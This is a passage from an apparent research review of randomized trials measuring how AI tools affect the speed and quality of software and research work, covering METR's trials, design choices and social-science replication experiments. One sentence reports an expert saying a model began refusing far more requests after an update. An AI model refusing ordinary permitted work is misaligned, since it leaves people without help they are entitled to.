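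The AI's output was also unreliable. Developers using Cursor accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three-quarters of them reported reading every line of AI-written code, and more than half reported often having to make major changes to it. In the labelled recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of the time on AI-allowed issues. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then deleted everything and wrote the code himself. Much of the time lost in a case like that would be spent on prompting and testing, which the 9% does not include.

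The other two explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker because it comes mostly from participants' comments, and the trial included no small or new projects for comparison. Developers reported that AI did worse in large projects, where it sometimes made unwanted edits in unrelated files. They also described unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line of code has to stay for the software to work with older data.

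Becker and colleagues describe the exercise as speculative because they had too little data to test so many explanations reliably. Familiarity and unwritten knowledge are probably the two explanations that matter most for research. A researcher who has used one set of interpretability tools for years resembles these developers, but may benefit much more from AI when trying an unfamiliar method. Anyone comparing fields would have to record how familiar each task is, or they could mistake a difference in familiarity for a difference between the fields.

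### How well the result stands up

The trial had only 16 developers, but it randomized 246 issues, and the width of the confidence interval depends mainly on the number of issues. The published interval treats the developers as fixed, so it covers uncertainty about AI's effect on these 16 people but not the chance involved in recruiting them rather than others. Becker and colleagues also computed an interval that accounts for this chance, by repeatedly resampling developers and then issues within each developer, and it was somewhat wider. Since the published interval starts at a slowdown of only 2%, a wider one may well include zero. The trial is therefore decent evidence of a slowdown among these developers and weaker evidence of one among experienced open-source developers in general. A large average time saving in either group would be hard to reconcile with the data.

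The effect also seems to have varied between developers, with about three-quarters of them slowed down. The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025) gives the account of Quentin Anthony, who took 38% less time with AI. He attributes the slowdown to developers spending too long with a model that always seemed close to a solution, and recommends limiting that time and starting new chats often. His result is weak evidence for this advice, though the advice may be good. No developer completed more than 28 issues, so the individual estimates are rough, and the best of 16 rough estimates will look impressive even if AI affects everyone equally.

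The slowdown did not clearly fade as developers gained practice with the tools. It was about the same when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues, and it showed no clear trend over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. This is evidence against the view of many critics that the slowdown came from inexperience. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models.

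The trial offers little evidence about developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. One such developer appeared to save about 25% of the time with AI, which some readers took as a sign that the tools help once developers have mastered them. After publication, a second developer reported having used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that developer down, and the estimated effect for the two combined is roughly zero. AI might still speed up people with hundreds of hours of practice. This would be hard to test, because heavy users may get worse at working without AI, which would make the tools look more helpful than they are.

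The outcome relies on self-reported times. Errors in those reports would bias the result only if they differed between the conditions, for instance if developers forgot to count breaks when working unaided. Becker and colleagues checked the reported times against the length of the screen recordings. For the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the developers' reports.

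Developers always knew whether they could use AI, since this can't be hidden from them. Their expectations are unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because they expected AI to save time, and wanting to be proved right would have biased the result toward a speedup. A more plausible worry is that the trial changed how they used AI. Several developers reported that taking part sometimes led them to use it when it wasn't helping. But those who described their use as normal were also slowed down, and any difference between the groups was unclear.

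Being recorded may also have sped up the work done without AI. One participant wrote that the recording kept him from getting distracted, so on issues where AI was disallowed he just sat down and coded. If developers are normally less focused, AI might compare more favourably in everyday work than it did in the trial. But developers were also recorded while using AI, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

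AI might also have increased the time spent on each issue by leading developers to do more work, such as adding tests that they would otherwise have skipped. Relative to the forecasts, developers wrote 47% more lines of code on AI-allowed issues, though a difference of that size could be due to chance, and longer code doesn't necessarily do more. However, developers who thought that AI had expanded their issues were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown. Setting the list of issues in advance stops people from splitting tasks, but they can still vary how thoroughly they do each one. The scope of research tasks can vary even more, since there is nearly always another experiment to run.

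The analysis excludes 13 issues that developers failed to finish (seven AI-disallowed and six AI-allowed) and 24 that they deliberately dropped, most often because the issues turned out to be too hard. If developers had abandoned hard issues mainly when AI was banned, the remaining AI-disallowed issues would be easier, making AI look worse than it was. Among the developers who left nothing unfinished, the slowdown was 21%, close to the overall figure. The developers also said the ban on AI was not why they dropped the 24 issues, and the experimenters reached the same conclusion after reviewing them.

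Participants may also have kept certain tasks off their lists from the start, which is harder to rule out. One developer later said he had done this because he didn't want to risk having to do important or daunting work without AI. He also found it hard to turn large, open-ended projects into neat issues, even though AI might have helped most with those projects. Another developer said the 19 issues he listed were relatively small and that he had judged them suitable in advance. He thought the slowdown was real and attributed it to the agent's errors and his own knowledge of the code.

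Omitting such tasks does not bias the comparison among the issues that developers did submit, because those issues were randomized after submission. But the estimate then covers only work that developers were willing to do without AI, and the effect on all their work could be very different. For example, if the tasks they held back would take a little over a quarter of their working time without AI, and AI halved the time for those tasks, the saving would cancel out the 19% slowdown on everything else. AI would then have no net effect on their total working time. Nobody knows how much work the 16 developers held back. METR concluded that such selection had made the estimates from its follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, unreliable.

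### Tools of early 2025

Developers worked on most of the issues in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. Many of them were new to Cursor's agent, and one participant recalls that he and the others worked on one task at a time, though he expected larger gains from running several agents in parallel. Becker and colleagues wrote that models that were faster, more reliable or better used could speed up the same developers on the same projects. Their estimate applies to the tools of February to June 2025 and doesn't show whether the agents of late 2026 save these developers time.

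## Choosing what to randomize when people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the same basic design, in which developers listed tasks from their own projects and METR randomized whether they could use AI on each one. By then many developers were handing whole tasks to agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and some no longer wanted to work without them. Their reluctance affected who joined the trial, which tasks they submitted and which ones they finished. METR concluded that the results were an unreliable signal of AI's current effect on productivity and began changing the design (METR, 2026).

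### What the second trial found

Ten developers from the first trial came back, and METR recruited 47 others from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories and earned $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 1.19 |
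| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 0.82 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 0.96 |

Both estimates from the second trial are time savings, but both intervals include zero. The apparent reversal among returning developers may not be real, because only ten of the original 16 came back, they did different tasks, and their interval slightly overlaps the first trial's.

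The bigger problem is that some developers and tasks are missing from the data. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even if they were paid and could choose their own tasks. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, even though, at the hourly rate, 20 hours of work paid $1,000 and two hours paid $100. The lower rate probably put some people off, but METR thinks the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

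Some developers were also less likely to finish a task once they learned that they couldn't use AI on it, and one finished none of these tasks. Unlike withholding, this makes the completed tasks differ between the two conditions. For example, each condition might have ten tasks, nine of which take two hours without AI and one of which takes twelve. If AI halves every time, the tasks average 1.5 hours with AI and 3 hours without, a time ratio of 0.50. If the developer abandons the twelve-hour task when AI is banned, the average without AI falls to 2 hours and the ratio rises to 0.75, so the measured saving drops from 50% to 25%.

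When developers do other work while an AI agent runs, it is hard to say how long a task took. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent, work on something else for 50 minutes while it runs, and then spend 10 minutes checking the result. The task took 20 minutes of the developer's attention, but 70 minutes from start to finish. If it would take an hour by hand, AI cut the attention required by two-thirds but increased the elapsed time by a sixth. Both measures are reasonable outcomes, but participants who log their hours without a clear rule will mix them up.

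Developers also told METR that the quality of the finished work sometimes differed between the conditions, and that they now attempted different tasks because of agents. METR judged all these measurement problems less severe than the refusals, but its *Progress Report* (2026) lists parallel agents alongside the refusals as a reason the method is "now unreliable".

### How withheld tasks distort a comparison

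Suppose a researcher has tasks that would take her 100 hours without AI. AI shortens 70 hours of this work by 10% and the other 30 hours by 75%, so it saves her 7 hours on the first group of tasks and 22.5 on the second, or 29.5% of her time. If she withholds the second group from the trial because she is unwilling to do those tasks without AI, the trial will show a saving of 10%, however many researchers like her it recruits.

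Withholding tasks can also bias a comparison between fields. Suppose ML engineers and interpretability researchers all have her mix of tasks, but only the ML engineers have got used to agents and withhold the tasks that AI shortens most. The measured time ratios are then 0.90 for ML engineering and 0.705 for interpretability. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.78, so AI seems to help interpretability considerably more, even though it helps both equally.

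Withholding tasks can also hide a real difference between fields, and this may be the more likely error. People withhold tasks because they expect AI to help with them, so they will tend to withhold the most in whichever field gains most. If AI really saved ML engineers 29.5% and interpretability researchers 10%, but the engineers withheld enough of the tasks where AI helps most, the trial could measure 10% in both fields.

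METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers, but that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected. The size of the bias depends on how much AI would have helped with the missing work. Developers in the first trial had some sense of which tasks AI would help with most, so AI would probably have saved more time on the withheld tasks than on the submitted ones. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the submitted data, supports this, finding a speedup of 12% on tasks with large forecast savings, compared with 6% overall.

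A designer can at least measure how much work the trial leaves out. Before the trial, each participant lists the tasks they expect to work on in the next few weeks, forecasts how long each would take without AI, and marks the ones they refuse to randomize. In the example above, the trial measures a 10% saving on 70% of the hours. AI could save between none and all of the remaining 30%, so the overall saving must be between 7% and 37%, assuming that AI doesn't slow the withheld tasks down. That range is too wide to be very informative, but it shows readers that the uncertainty comes from refusals rather than from a small sample. If participants refuse to randomize 30% of the hours in one field and 5% in the other, the savings measured in the two fields aren't directly comparable.

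### Randomizing tasks or people

METR randomized tasks, which makes good use of a small sample because lasting differences in skill between participants cancel out. But it also lets participants leave a task off the list if they don't want to risk having to do it without AI.

Randomizing by task also lets one condition affect the other. A researcher might use an agent on Monday to write a function that loads a model's internal activations, then reuse the function on Tuesday for a task on which AI is disallowed. AI has then sped up the unaided task, so the trial understates how much time AI saves. The trial can also overstate the time saved if she checks on an agent every few minutes during an AI-disallowed task, because the interruptions slow that task down.

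Randomizing people instead of tasks avoids most of these problems. Each participant works either with AI or without it for the whole trial, so nobody can hold back a favourite task to avoid doing it without AI, and AI used on one task can't help with the same person's unaided work. Agents running in parallel also cause less trouble, because the experimenter can time the whole list of tasks instead of each one. But participants have to fix their lists before they learn which condition they are in, because someone who knows she will have no AI for a month will plan different work.

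The drawback is that people may refuse the whole trial instead of individual tasks. Anyone who joins now has an even chance of having no AI at all, and METR expects this to make the selection of developers worse. Some people will join, then leave when they are assigned to work without AI. They will probably be the ones who rely on AI most, which would leave a control group of people who work unusually well without it. Refusals can also end a trial, as when Microsoft gave up its Copilot experiment after developers in the control group began asking for the tool.

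METR also notes that randomizing people gives less power to detect an effect than randomizing tasks. Suppose 20 researchers do 15 tasks each, and lasting differences between researchers account for a fifth of the variation in log completion times, while differences between tasks account for the rest. Assigning half of the researchers to each condition would then give an estimate with 4.75 times the variance of one from assigning half of each researcher's tasks to each condition, so matching the task-level trial's precision would take 95 researchers instead of 20. Few subfields of AI safety could spare that many people for a trial, though timing everyone on a few tasks beforehand and adjusting for the results would reduce the number needed.

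### Crossover trials and carry-over

A crossover design is a compromise in which each participant works in both conditions at different times. Half the researchers might use AI in the first fortnight and go without it in the second, while the other half do the reverse. Each person serves as their own comparison, and nobody has to give up AI for long. The order has to be random, since otherwise practice or fatigue would favour one condition.

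The gain in precision can be large. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, reanalyse a survey experiment in which 453 people rated their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order. Using both answers roughly halved the standard error compared with using only the first. Matching that precision with first answers alone would have taken more than four times as many people. A crossover trial of researchers would gain less precision, because each researcher would do a different task in each period, and their two task times would be less alike than two answers to nearly the same question.

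The main risk is carry-over, where the first period affects results in the second. In medicine, experimenters can wait between periods until the first drug has left the body. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out that this is often impossible in software engineering experiments, because participants would have to unlearn a tool or technique.

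Carry-over causes bias only when it differs between the two orders. In an invented trial, tasks take 120 minutes without AI, and AI saves 30 minutes. People who start without AI learn enough about the code to save 20 minutes on their second task, while people who start with AI learn nothing useful.

| Order | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| With AI, then without | 90 minutes | 120 minutes |
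| Without AI, then with | 120 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Difference made by AI | −30 minutes | −50 minutes |

Averaging the two differences gives a saving of 40 minutes, although the true saving is 30. Liu and Zhang derive the general rule. Let *τ* be the average effect of AI, and let *δ* be the average carry-over from starting without AI minus the average carry-over from starting with it:

first-period difference = *τ*

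second-period difference = *τ* + *δ*

pooled estimate = *τ* + *δ*/2

In the example *τ* is −30 and *δ* is −20, so the pooled estimate is −40. If people had learned the same amount in both orders, *δ* would be zero and the pooled estimate would be correct despite the carry-over.

The gap could go in either direction. Shen and Tamkin's AI group had lower quiz scores, which suggests that starting with AI may leave people less prepared for unaided work. That would exaggerate the saving, as in the table. But a researcher who starts with AI may finish the first fortnight with a set of useful scripts, which would speed up her unaided work and make AI look less helpful.

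Liu and Zhang argue against the common precaution of testing for carry-over and using both periods only if the test finds none. Under mild conditions, the test is weaker than a test of the main effect that uses only the first period, so it will often miss a gap big enough to matter. Confidence intervals from this two-step procedure also tend to contain the true value less often than they should. They recommend arguing in advance why the gap should be close to zero and then reporting how large it would have to be to overturn the result. In the invented trial, leaving sampling error aside, a pooled saving of 40 minutes would be entirely spurious only if *δ* were −80. Starting without AI would then have to save people 80 minutes more on the second task than starting with it, which is hard to believe for a two-hour task.

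Few software researchers account for carry-over in their analysis. Frattini and colleagues reviewed 67 crossover experiments from papers that cited the same guidelines on how to analyse them, and only about 3% included carry-over in the statistical model. The median experiment had 21 participants, so most could not have measured carry-over precisely even if they had included it.

Crossover trials of AI assistance already exist. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, recorded brain activity, eye movements and other signals while students at two universities programmed with and without AI. When students used AI, they showed signs of lower mental engagement, which appeared in the brain signal during the first task but in the blink rate during the second. Carry-over could explain this pattern, but so could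 chance or a difference between the tasks.

In a longer trial, people can also move work between periods. A researcher who knows AI will be available next week can leave the tedious plotting until then and spend this week reading papers. The two periods would then contain different work because people chose which tasks to do with AI, which is also why usage records are misleading. To prevent this, the experimenter can draw tasks at random from a list and assign them to the first or second period before telling anyone which period includes AI.

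### Randomizing whole teams

Researchers on one team share code, trade prompts and review each other's work. If one of them uses an agent to build a tool for inspecting a model, colleagues assigned to work without AI will use the tool too. Paskov and colleagues call this indirect exposure "spillover", and the people they interviewed considered it a particular risk in labs and workplaces. Assigning whole teams to one condition keeps most of the sharing within that condition. It also means the results include any extra work that AI use creates for colleagues, such as additional reviewing.

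The obvious weakness of randomizing whole teams is low precision. Suppose a company has six interpretability teams and randomly chooses three to get AI. There are 20 ways to choose the three. Even if AI had no effect, the three teams with AI would all finish ahead of the other three, or all behind them, in 2 of those 20 assignments, or one time in ten. Collecting more data within each team can't fix this, because that data can't show whether the three teams with AI were already faster.

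One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended using phased roll-outs, since companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once. If a company randomly chooses which teams get the tool first, the remaining teams serve as the control group, and they only have to wait for a new tool rather than give up one they already have. But the wait has to be much longer than at the manufacturer in Cui and colleagues' study, where the last teams got Copilot within about six weeks of the first.

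### Keeping the conditions apart

Even with the right unit of randomization, people in the AI-disallowed condition may use AI anyway. Paskov and colleagues call this contamination, and one of their experts contrasts it with a drug trial, where the control group would struggle to get the drug. If AI halves the time for a task and people secretly use it on a quarter of their AI-disallowed tasks, the average time in that condition falls to 87.5% of what it would be without AI. The measured time ratio is then 0.57 instead of 0.50. A quarter is realistic, since about that share of control participants broke the rules in the second of Shen and Tamkin's pilots.

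To limit contamination, some interviewees monitored the control group's use of language models, blocked the relevant websites or handed out restricted laptops. Others scheduled the two groups at different times to keep them apart, or offered an amnesty after the study so that people could admit to cheating without losing their pay. Paskov and colleagues add that rewarding good performance makes a study more realistic but gives the control group a reason to cheat.

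Blocking AI is harder to enforce in some fields than in others, which can bias a comparison between them. An ML engineer speeding up a kernel can work on a machine with no access to any language model, but a researcher evaluating a language model has to query it all day and could easily ask it to fix her code too. The rules would need to let her study the model without using it as an assistant, for example by giving her access only through a program that logs every prompt. Otherwise the no-AI condition would be more contaminated in evaluation work, and the trial would underestimate how much AI helps there.

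The AI may also change during a trial. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone's model changes on the same day, random assignment still gives a fair comparison, but the result is an average over two versions. If participants have different versions at the same time, those in the same condition aren't all getting the same treatment. The best protection is a guarantee from the provider to keep a fixed version available for the whole study. Without one, a trial that compares fields should at least run them in the same weeks. If interpretability researchers were tested in spring and ML engineers in autumn, a difference between the fields could be due to changes in the AI.

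Differences in skill with AI can also distort results. An expert from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that novices may show little uplift because they don't know how to use the tool, and that the same people might do much better after six months of learning. If one field has had more practice with agents, that could bias a comparison between fields, just as a difference in research experience could. The interviewees suggested measuring skill in advance, randomizing separately within skill levels, training everyone before the start, or adjusting for skill in the analysis. Training can narrow the gap itself, but a half-hour introduction won't bring a novice up to the level of someone who has used AI daily for a year.

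### What to compare AI with

Refusals would be less of a problem if the comparison condition were less restrictive. Paskov and colleagues report that experimenters have used comparison conditions ranging from basic internet search to help from human experts. The choice changes the result even when the AI under study stays the same. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI, 90 with autocomplete only, 70 with last year's agent and 50 with the current one. The current agent saves 50 minutes compared with no AI, 40 compared with autocomplete and 20 compared with last year's agent.

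| Comparison condition | Time ratio for the current agent | What the trial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.50 | The whole contribution of AI |
| Autocomplete only | 0.56 | The contribution of agents and chat assistants |
| Last year's agent | 0.71 | A year of progress in the tools |

All of these ratios are correct, but a reader who compared one field's 0.50 with another's 0.71 would wrongly conclude that the fields differ. A trial of two fields therefore has to use the same comparison condition in both.

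Banning AI entirely gives the ratio people usually have in mind when they ask how much AI speeds up research, and it allows comparison with most earlier trials. But the meaning of that ratio is changing as researchers adapt to AI. A researcher who has used agents every day for two years may have forgotten commands she once knew, and may have organised her projects around what agents do well. Taking AI away from her for a week measures how much she loses from a sudden withdrawal, which could be more than she originally gained by adopting it. People without such habits are also not easy to find. Borg and colleagues expected developers with no previous exposure to AI to become harder to find, and thought their experiment might be one of the last chances to study people with little experience of reviewing AI-written code.

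Allowing autocomplete probably makes a trial easier to join and the rule easier to enforce, since an editor can offer completions with its agent switched off. It is a sensible choice for measuring what agents add, but it doesn't solve the refusal problem, because the people who refuse to work without AI are mostly thinking of agents.

### Testing an older model against a newer one

Another option is to give everyone AI and randomize which model they get. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomized more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or with none, on set tasks averaging about 26 minutes. Using a model released a year later reduced completion time by about 8%. In an earlier trial, reported under the same title (Merali, 2024), 300 translators did 1,800 tasks, also with one of 13 models or none, and a tenfold increase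 in training compute went with a 12.3% improvement in speed.

Part of the 8% may reflect the gap between having any model and having none, rather than progress between models, because the analysis treats people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The participants also used a plain chat interface, so the result is only weak evidence about agents. A trial with researchers could avoid the first problem by leaving out the no-AI group when estimating the difference between models.

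Far fewer people would refuse to work with last year's model than with no AI. Experimenters may also be able to hide which model each participant has, which they can't do when comparing AI with no AI, although the speed and quality of the answers might reveal it. This design needs no new method, since experimenters can still randomize by task, person, period or team. A phased roll-out of a new model inside an AI company would be a good opportunity to run such a trial.

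A trial that compares this year's model with last year's cannot estimate the whole effect of AI. Suppose that last year's model already halved the time for ML engineering and did nothing for interpretability, and that this year's model cuts the remaining time by 20% in both fields. The trial would find a time ratio of 0.80 in each field. Compared with no AI, the ratios are 0.40 and 0.80, so AI makes ML engineering 2.5 times as fast and interpretability only 1.25 times as fast. The trial would correctly show that the gap between the fields did not widen during the year, but it would not detect the gap that already existed.

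Researchers could estimate the new model's effect against no AI by multiplying the new ratio, which compares it with last year's model, by an older estimate of last year's model against no AI. If the older estimate was 0.70 and the new ratio is 0.71, tasks now take about half as long with AI as without it. But this works only if both trials had similar people, tasks and rules, and the result combines the errors in both estimates. If the older estimate was biased because people withheld tasks, every later estimate based on it would be biased too.

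The designer also has to decide what "last year's AI" includes. Companies improve both the model and the software around it, so an old model inside today's agent is a combination nobody used last year. People who have since learned to hand over large tasks may give the old model more than it can manage and do worse with it than they did last year, which would make progress look too fast. Using the same software with both models isolates the model's effect, while bringing back the old software too comes closer to comparing one year's tools with the next.

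People's work with a model may also improve less than the model itself does. In Merali's trial, the quality of the models' unaided work rose with computing power, while the quality of people's work with the models hardly changed. Merali suggests that users stop once the result is good enough. If so, a trial could find no benefit from a newer model even if people could have done much better work with it.

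### METR's proposed remedies

METR proposes several changes, including shorter and more intensive trials, higher pay and a return to set tasks. Higher pay is the simplest, but the first trial paid $150 an hour and at least one developer still kept important and daunting tasks off his list. Pay compensates people for their time but doesn't keep their projects on schedule. Researchers at AI companies have even less to gain from a fee, so their employers would have to allow for the delay in their deadlines.

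Participants might well agree to two days without AI when they would refuse two months. A shorter trial also leaves less time for models to change or for people to start cheating. However, participants can put off tasks that suit AI until the two days are over, so the experimenter needs a list of everything they plan to do in the following weeks and has to pick the tasks from it. Many research tasks take longer than two days, so a trial this short would exclude some of the work that matters most for the comparison.

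If the experimenters set the tasks, participants can't withhold any. But the result then covers only tasks that the experimenters thought of, as in the Copilot experiments. Participants also no longer work on code they know well, and their familiarity with the code was one of the better-supported explanations for the slowdown in METR's first trial. They can still quit when they learn that they have to do a task without AI, but they have less reason to, because none of their own projects depends on it.

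An easier change would be to assign fewer tasks to the AI-disallowed condition. Many developers objected to doing half of their work without AI, and fewer might object to a fifth. A trial that disallows AI on 20% of tasks instead of 50% needs about 56% more tasks for the same precision, assuming equal variation in both conditions. The extra tasks are worth running if the change brings back the tasks and people with the most to gain from AI. It can also be combined with any of METR's proposals.

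METR does not appear to have tested its remedies in a new randomized trial. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a survey in which technical workers reported a median threefold gain in speed. In October, that survey was the only study of human productivity listed in METR's *Featured Research*. From August to October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the evidence included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that staff in informal polls had put their speedup as high as twelvefold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Neither account mentions a randomized trial.

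Anyone planning a trial across research fields would therefore be relying on remedies that seem untested on this problem. A small pilot could show which are needed. Researchers in each field would list their tasks for the next month and mark those they would refuse to do without AI, with only last year's model, or with a one-in-five chance of having to work without AI. If refusals are rare and similar across fields, randomizing tasks is still the most efficient choice. If they are common in ML engineering and rare in interpretability, a trial comparing current AI with last year's model would be safer, though it could show only whether the gap between the fields is growing.

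## Trials in which the participants did research

Few randomized studies have had participants do research rather than write software. Participants checked published results, revised their own papers, carried out research ideas or assessed medical studies, and in one trial novices attempted laboratory biology. None of the studies focused on interpretability or on evaluating AI models. They randomized different things, so some do not measure the effect of AI assistance.

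### Checking published results

The Institute for Replication, whose researchers check published social science, held seven "AI Replication Games" between February and November 2024. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, report the results for 288 researchers in 103 teams. The participants ranged from master's students to professors. The organisers drew teams of about three at random from people who used the same statistical software and attended in the same way, in person or online. They then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions:

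- Human-only teams could not use any AI.
- AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4 or GPT-4o, as much or as little as they liked.
- AI-led teams had to get ChatGPT to do the work, and were not supposed to read the article, the data or the code themselves.

Each team received an article from a leading journal, along with its data and code. They had seven hours to reproduce the published numbers with the code, look for errors in the code, and propose and run two robustness checks, which are extra analyses to see whether a result holds under different choices of method. The organisers used 12 articles, and each event included two with errors they already knew about.

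| Outcome | Human-only (33 teams) | AI-assisted (35 teams) | AI-led (35 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them, successful teams only | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Reported running two good robustness checks | 79% | 80% | 46% |

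Only the comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams resembles the trials with programmers. ChatGPT made no detectable difference to the share of teams that reproduced the results, but 94% of human-only teams succeeded, which left little room for a difference. The organisers had chosen results that they could reproduce themselves with small adjustments, such as changing file paths. Harder articles might have revealed a benefit or a harm.

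The times are more informative in principle, but they varied too much within each group to support a firm conclusion. On average, AI-assisted teams took slightly longer, with a time ratio of 1.14. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 21 minutes less with AI (a saving of about a quarter) to 44 minutes more (an increase of about a half). An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025), also gives medians, which were lower with AI (72 minutes) than without (78 minutes). A few AI-assisted teams needed almost the whole day, which raised their group's average but not its median.

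In focus groups the following April, AI-assisted participants, who had already heard the main results, said that ChatGPT had sped things up. The measured times neither confirm nor rule out a speedup. METR's developers also mistakenly believed that AI had sped up their work.

#### Fewer errors found with AI

The two groups differed most clearly in how many major errors they found, meaning errors that could in principle affect an article's claims. After adjustment for differences such as the event and the participants' seniority, AI-assisted teams found about one fewer per team, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The trial would have missed this difference if it had recorded only whether and when teams reproduced the results. A trial of evaluation work could miss a similar difference if it recorded only whether and when researchers finished a safety test, since one who finishes just as quickly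 but overlooks a bug in the scoring code may do more harm than good.

One possible reason is that teams followed ChatGPT's suggestions instead of reading the code closely. Another is that they stopped looking sooner. Teams could leave whenever they thought they had finished, and every participant became a co-author of the paper regardless of how well their team did. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that these incentives may have led some teams to save effort and rely too much on AI.

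The result also needs some caution because, in the working paper, the gap in errors appeared only among teams using the statistical program Stata. Stata teams and R teams worked on different articles, so the software may not be the reason, and the finding could depend on a few articles that happened to contain many errors. Measured by the share of a paper's known errors that a team missed, AI-assisted teams did only 4 percentage points worse than human-only teams, with an interval from 5 points better to 14 points worse. Both groups missed most of the known errors.

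Counting errors also takes judgement, and the counts changed between the two versions of the paper:

| Errors found per team | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, 2025 version | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Minor, 2026 version | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major, 2025 version | 1.36 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Major, 2026 version | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The teams and their work were the same, so the change presumably comes from how the researchers counted and classified what the teams had reported. It reversed the order of human-only and AI-assisted teams on minor errors, and it also reversed an exploratory result. In the 2025 version, the AI-assisted teams that prompted ChatGPT less had found more errors, and in the 2026 version they had found fewer. The reproduction rates did not change, and human-only teams found the most major errors in both versions, which makes those results more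 credible. Researchers running a trial that counts errors should set the rules for classifying them before the trial starts.

#### What the AI-led teams show

Participants in the AI-led condition could not read the paper, so the condition does not test assistance. It comes closer to measuring what ChatGPT could do with people passing files and error messages back and forth. Its average time of 180 minutes makes it look faster than it was, because the average covers only the 13 teams that succeeded. Counting every failed team as having used all seven hours gives an average of 331 minutes, compared with 102 for human-only teams calculated the same way.

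Brodeur and colleagues expected their 37% to be a lower bound, and it is now badly out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) finds that Claude Code and Codex, which can run the code themselves, reproduce a large share of the results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents re-implement the analyses of 48 papers that people had already verified as reproducible. Such studies, like Anthropic's work with automated alignment researchers, measure what AI does alone rather than how much it helps people, but they affect which trials are worth running. When an agent can reproduce an article by itself, timing people on that task is less useful than testing whether a person working with the agent catches errors that the agent would miss. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a case study of a benchmark for reproducing papers, includes a small randomized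 experiment on what people gain from working with an agent.

### Sending AI feedback to authors

The replication games took a day of each participant's time. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, ran an experiment that required nothing of the participants, so it could be far larger. They randomly assigned papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January and June 2024 to receive AI feedback or not. Researchers with papers in the feedback group got an email with a private link to comments on their paper, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check, while those in the control group got nothing. The outcome was the number of new versions of the paper that the researchers posted within a month.

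Wang and colleagues randomized 34,340 papers and analysed 31,020. The feedback went out one to five months after posting, and they excluded papers that had already been revised by then. Unlike Peng and colleagues' exclusion of programmers who did not finish, this exclusion is harmless, because the revisions came before the experimenters had contacted anyone.

Papers with feedback had 0.044 revisions on average, 12.55% more than the 0.039 for papers without it. The emails led to one extra revision for every 200 papers that received feedback, or fewer than 80 across the 15,542 papers in the feedback group.

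The difference is barely statistically significant. Treating revisions as rare, independent events gives a rough 95% interval from 1% to 24% for the relative increase. This is an intention-to-treat estimate, so the effect on authors who read the comments was probably larger.

#### Why a revision is weak evidence of better research

A new version of a paper might correct a proof, add a missing acknowledgement, or make the paper worse if the author follows bad advice. Wang and colleagues compared the old and new versions and found little difference between the groups in surface edits, but a tendency towards more substantive ones in the feedback group. They describe this analysis as exploratory. Nobody graded whether the revised papers were better or measured how long authors spent on the comments. Authors who read the comments carefully and rightly concluded that their paper needed no changes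 would count as unaffected.

The email itself may also have prompted revisions by reminding authors of fixes they had been meaning to make. Sending some authors a similar email without comments would have separated this effect from that of the feedback, but Wang and colleagues rejected the idea because authors might have dismissed such an email as spam. They argue that the comments mattered, partly because authors who received them later used more AI in their own writing. Among authors with little sign of previous AI use, a detector attributed 15.0% of the text in their later abstracts to AI, compared with 14.2% in the control group. This is weak support, since an email about AI feedback could lead people to try AI tools even if they learned nothing from the feedback.

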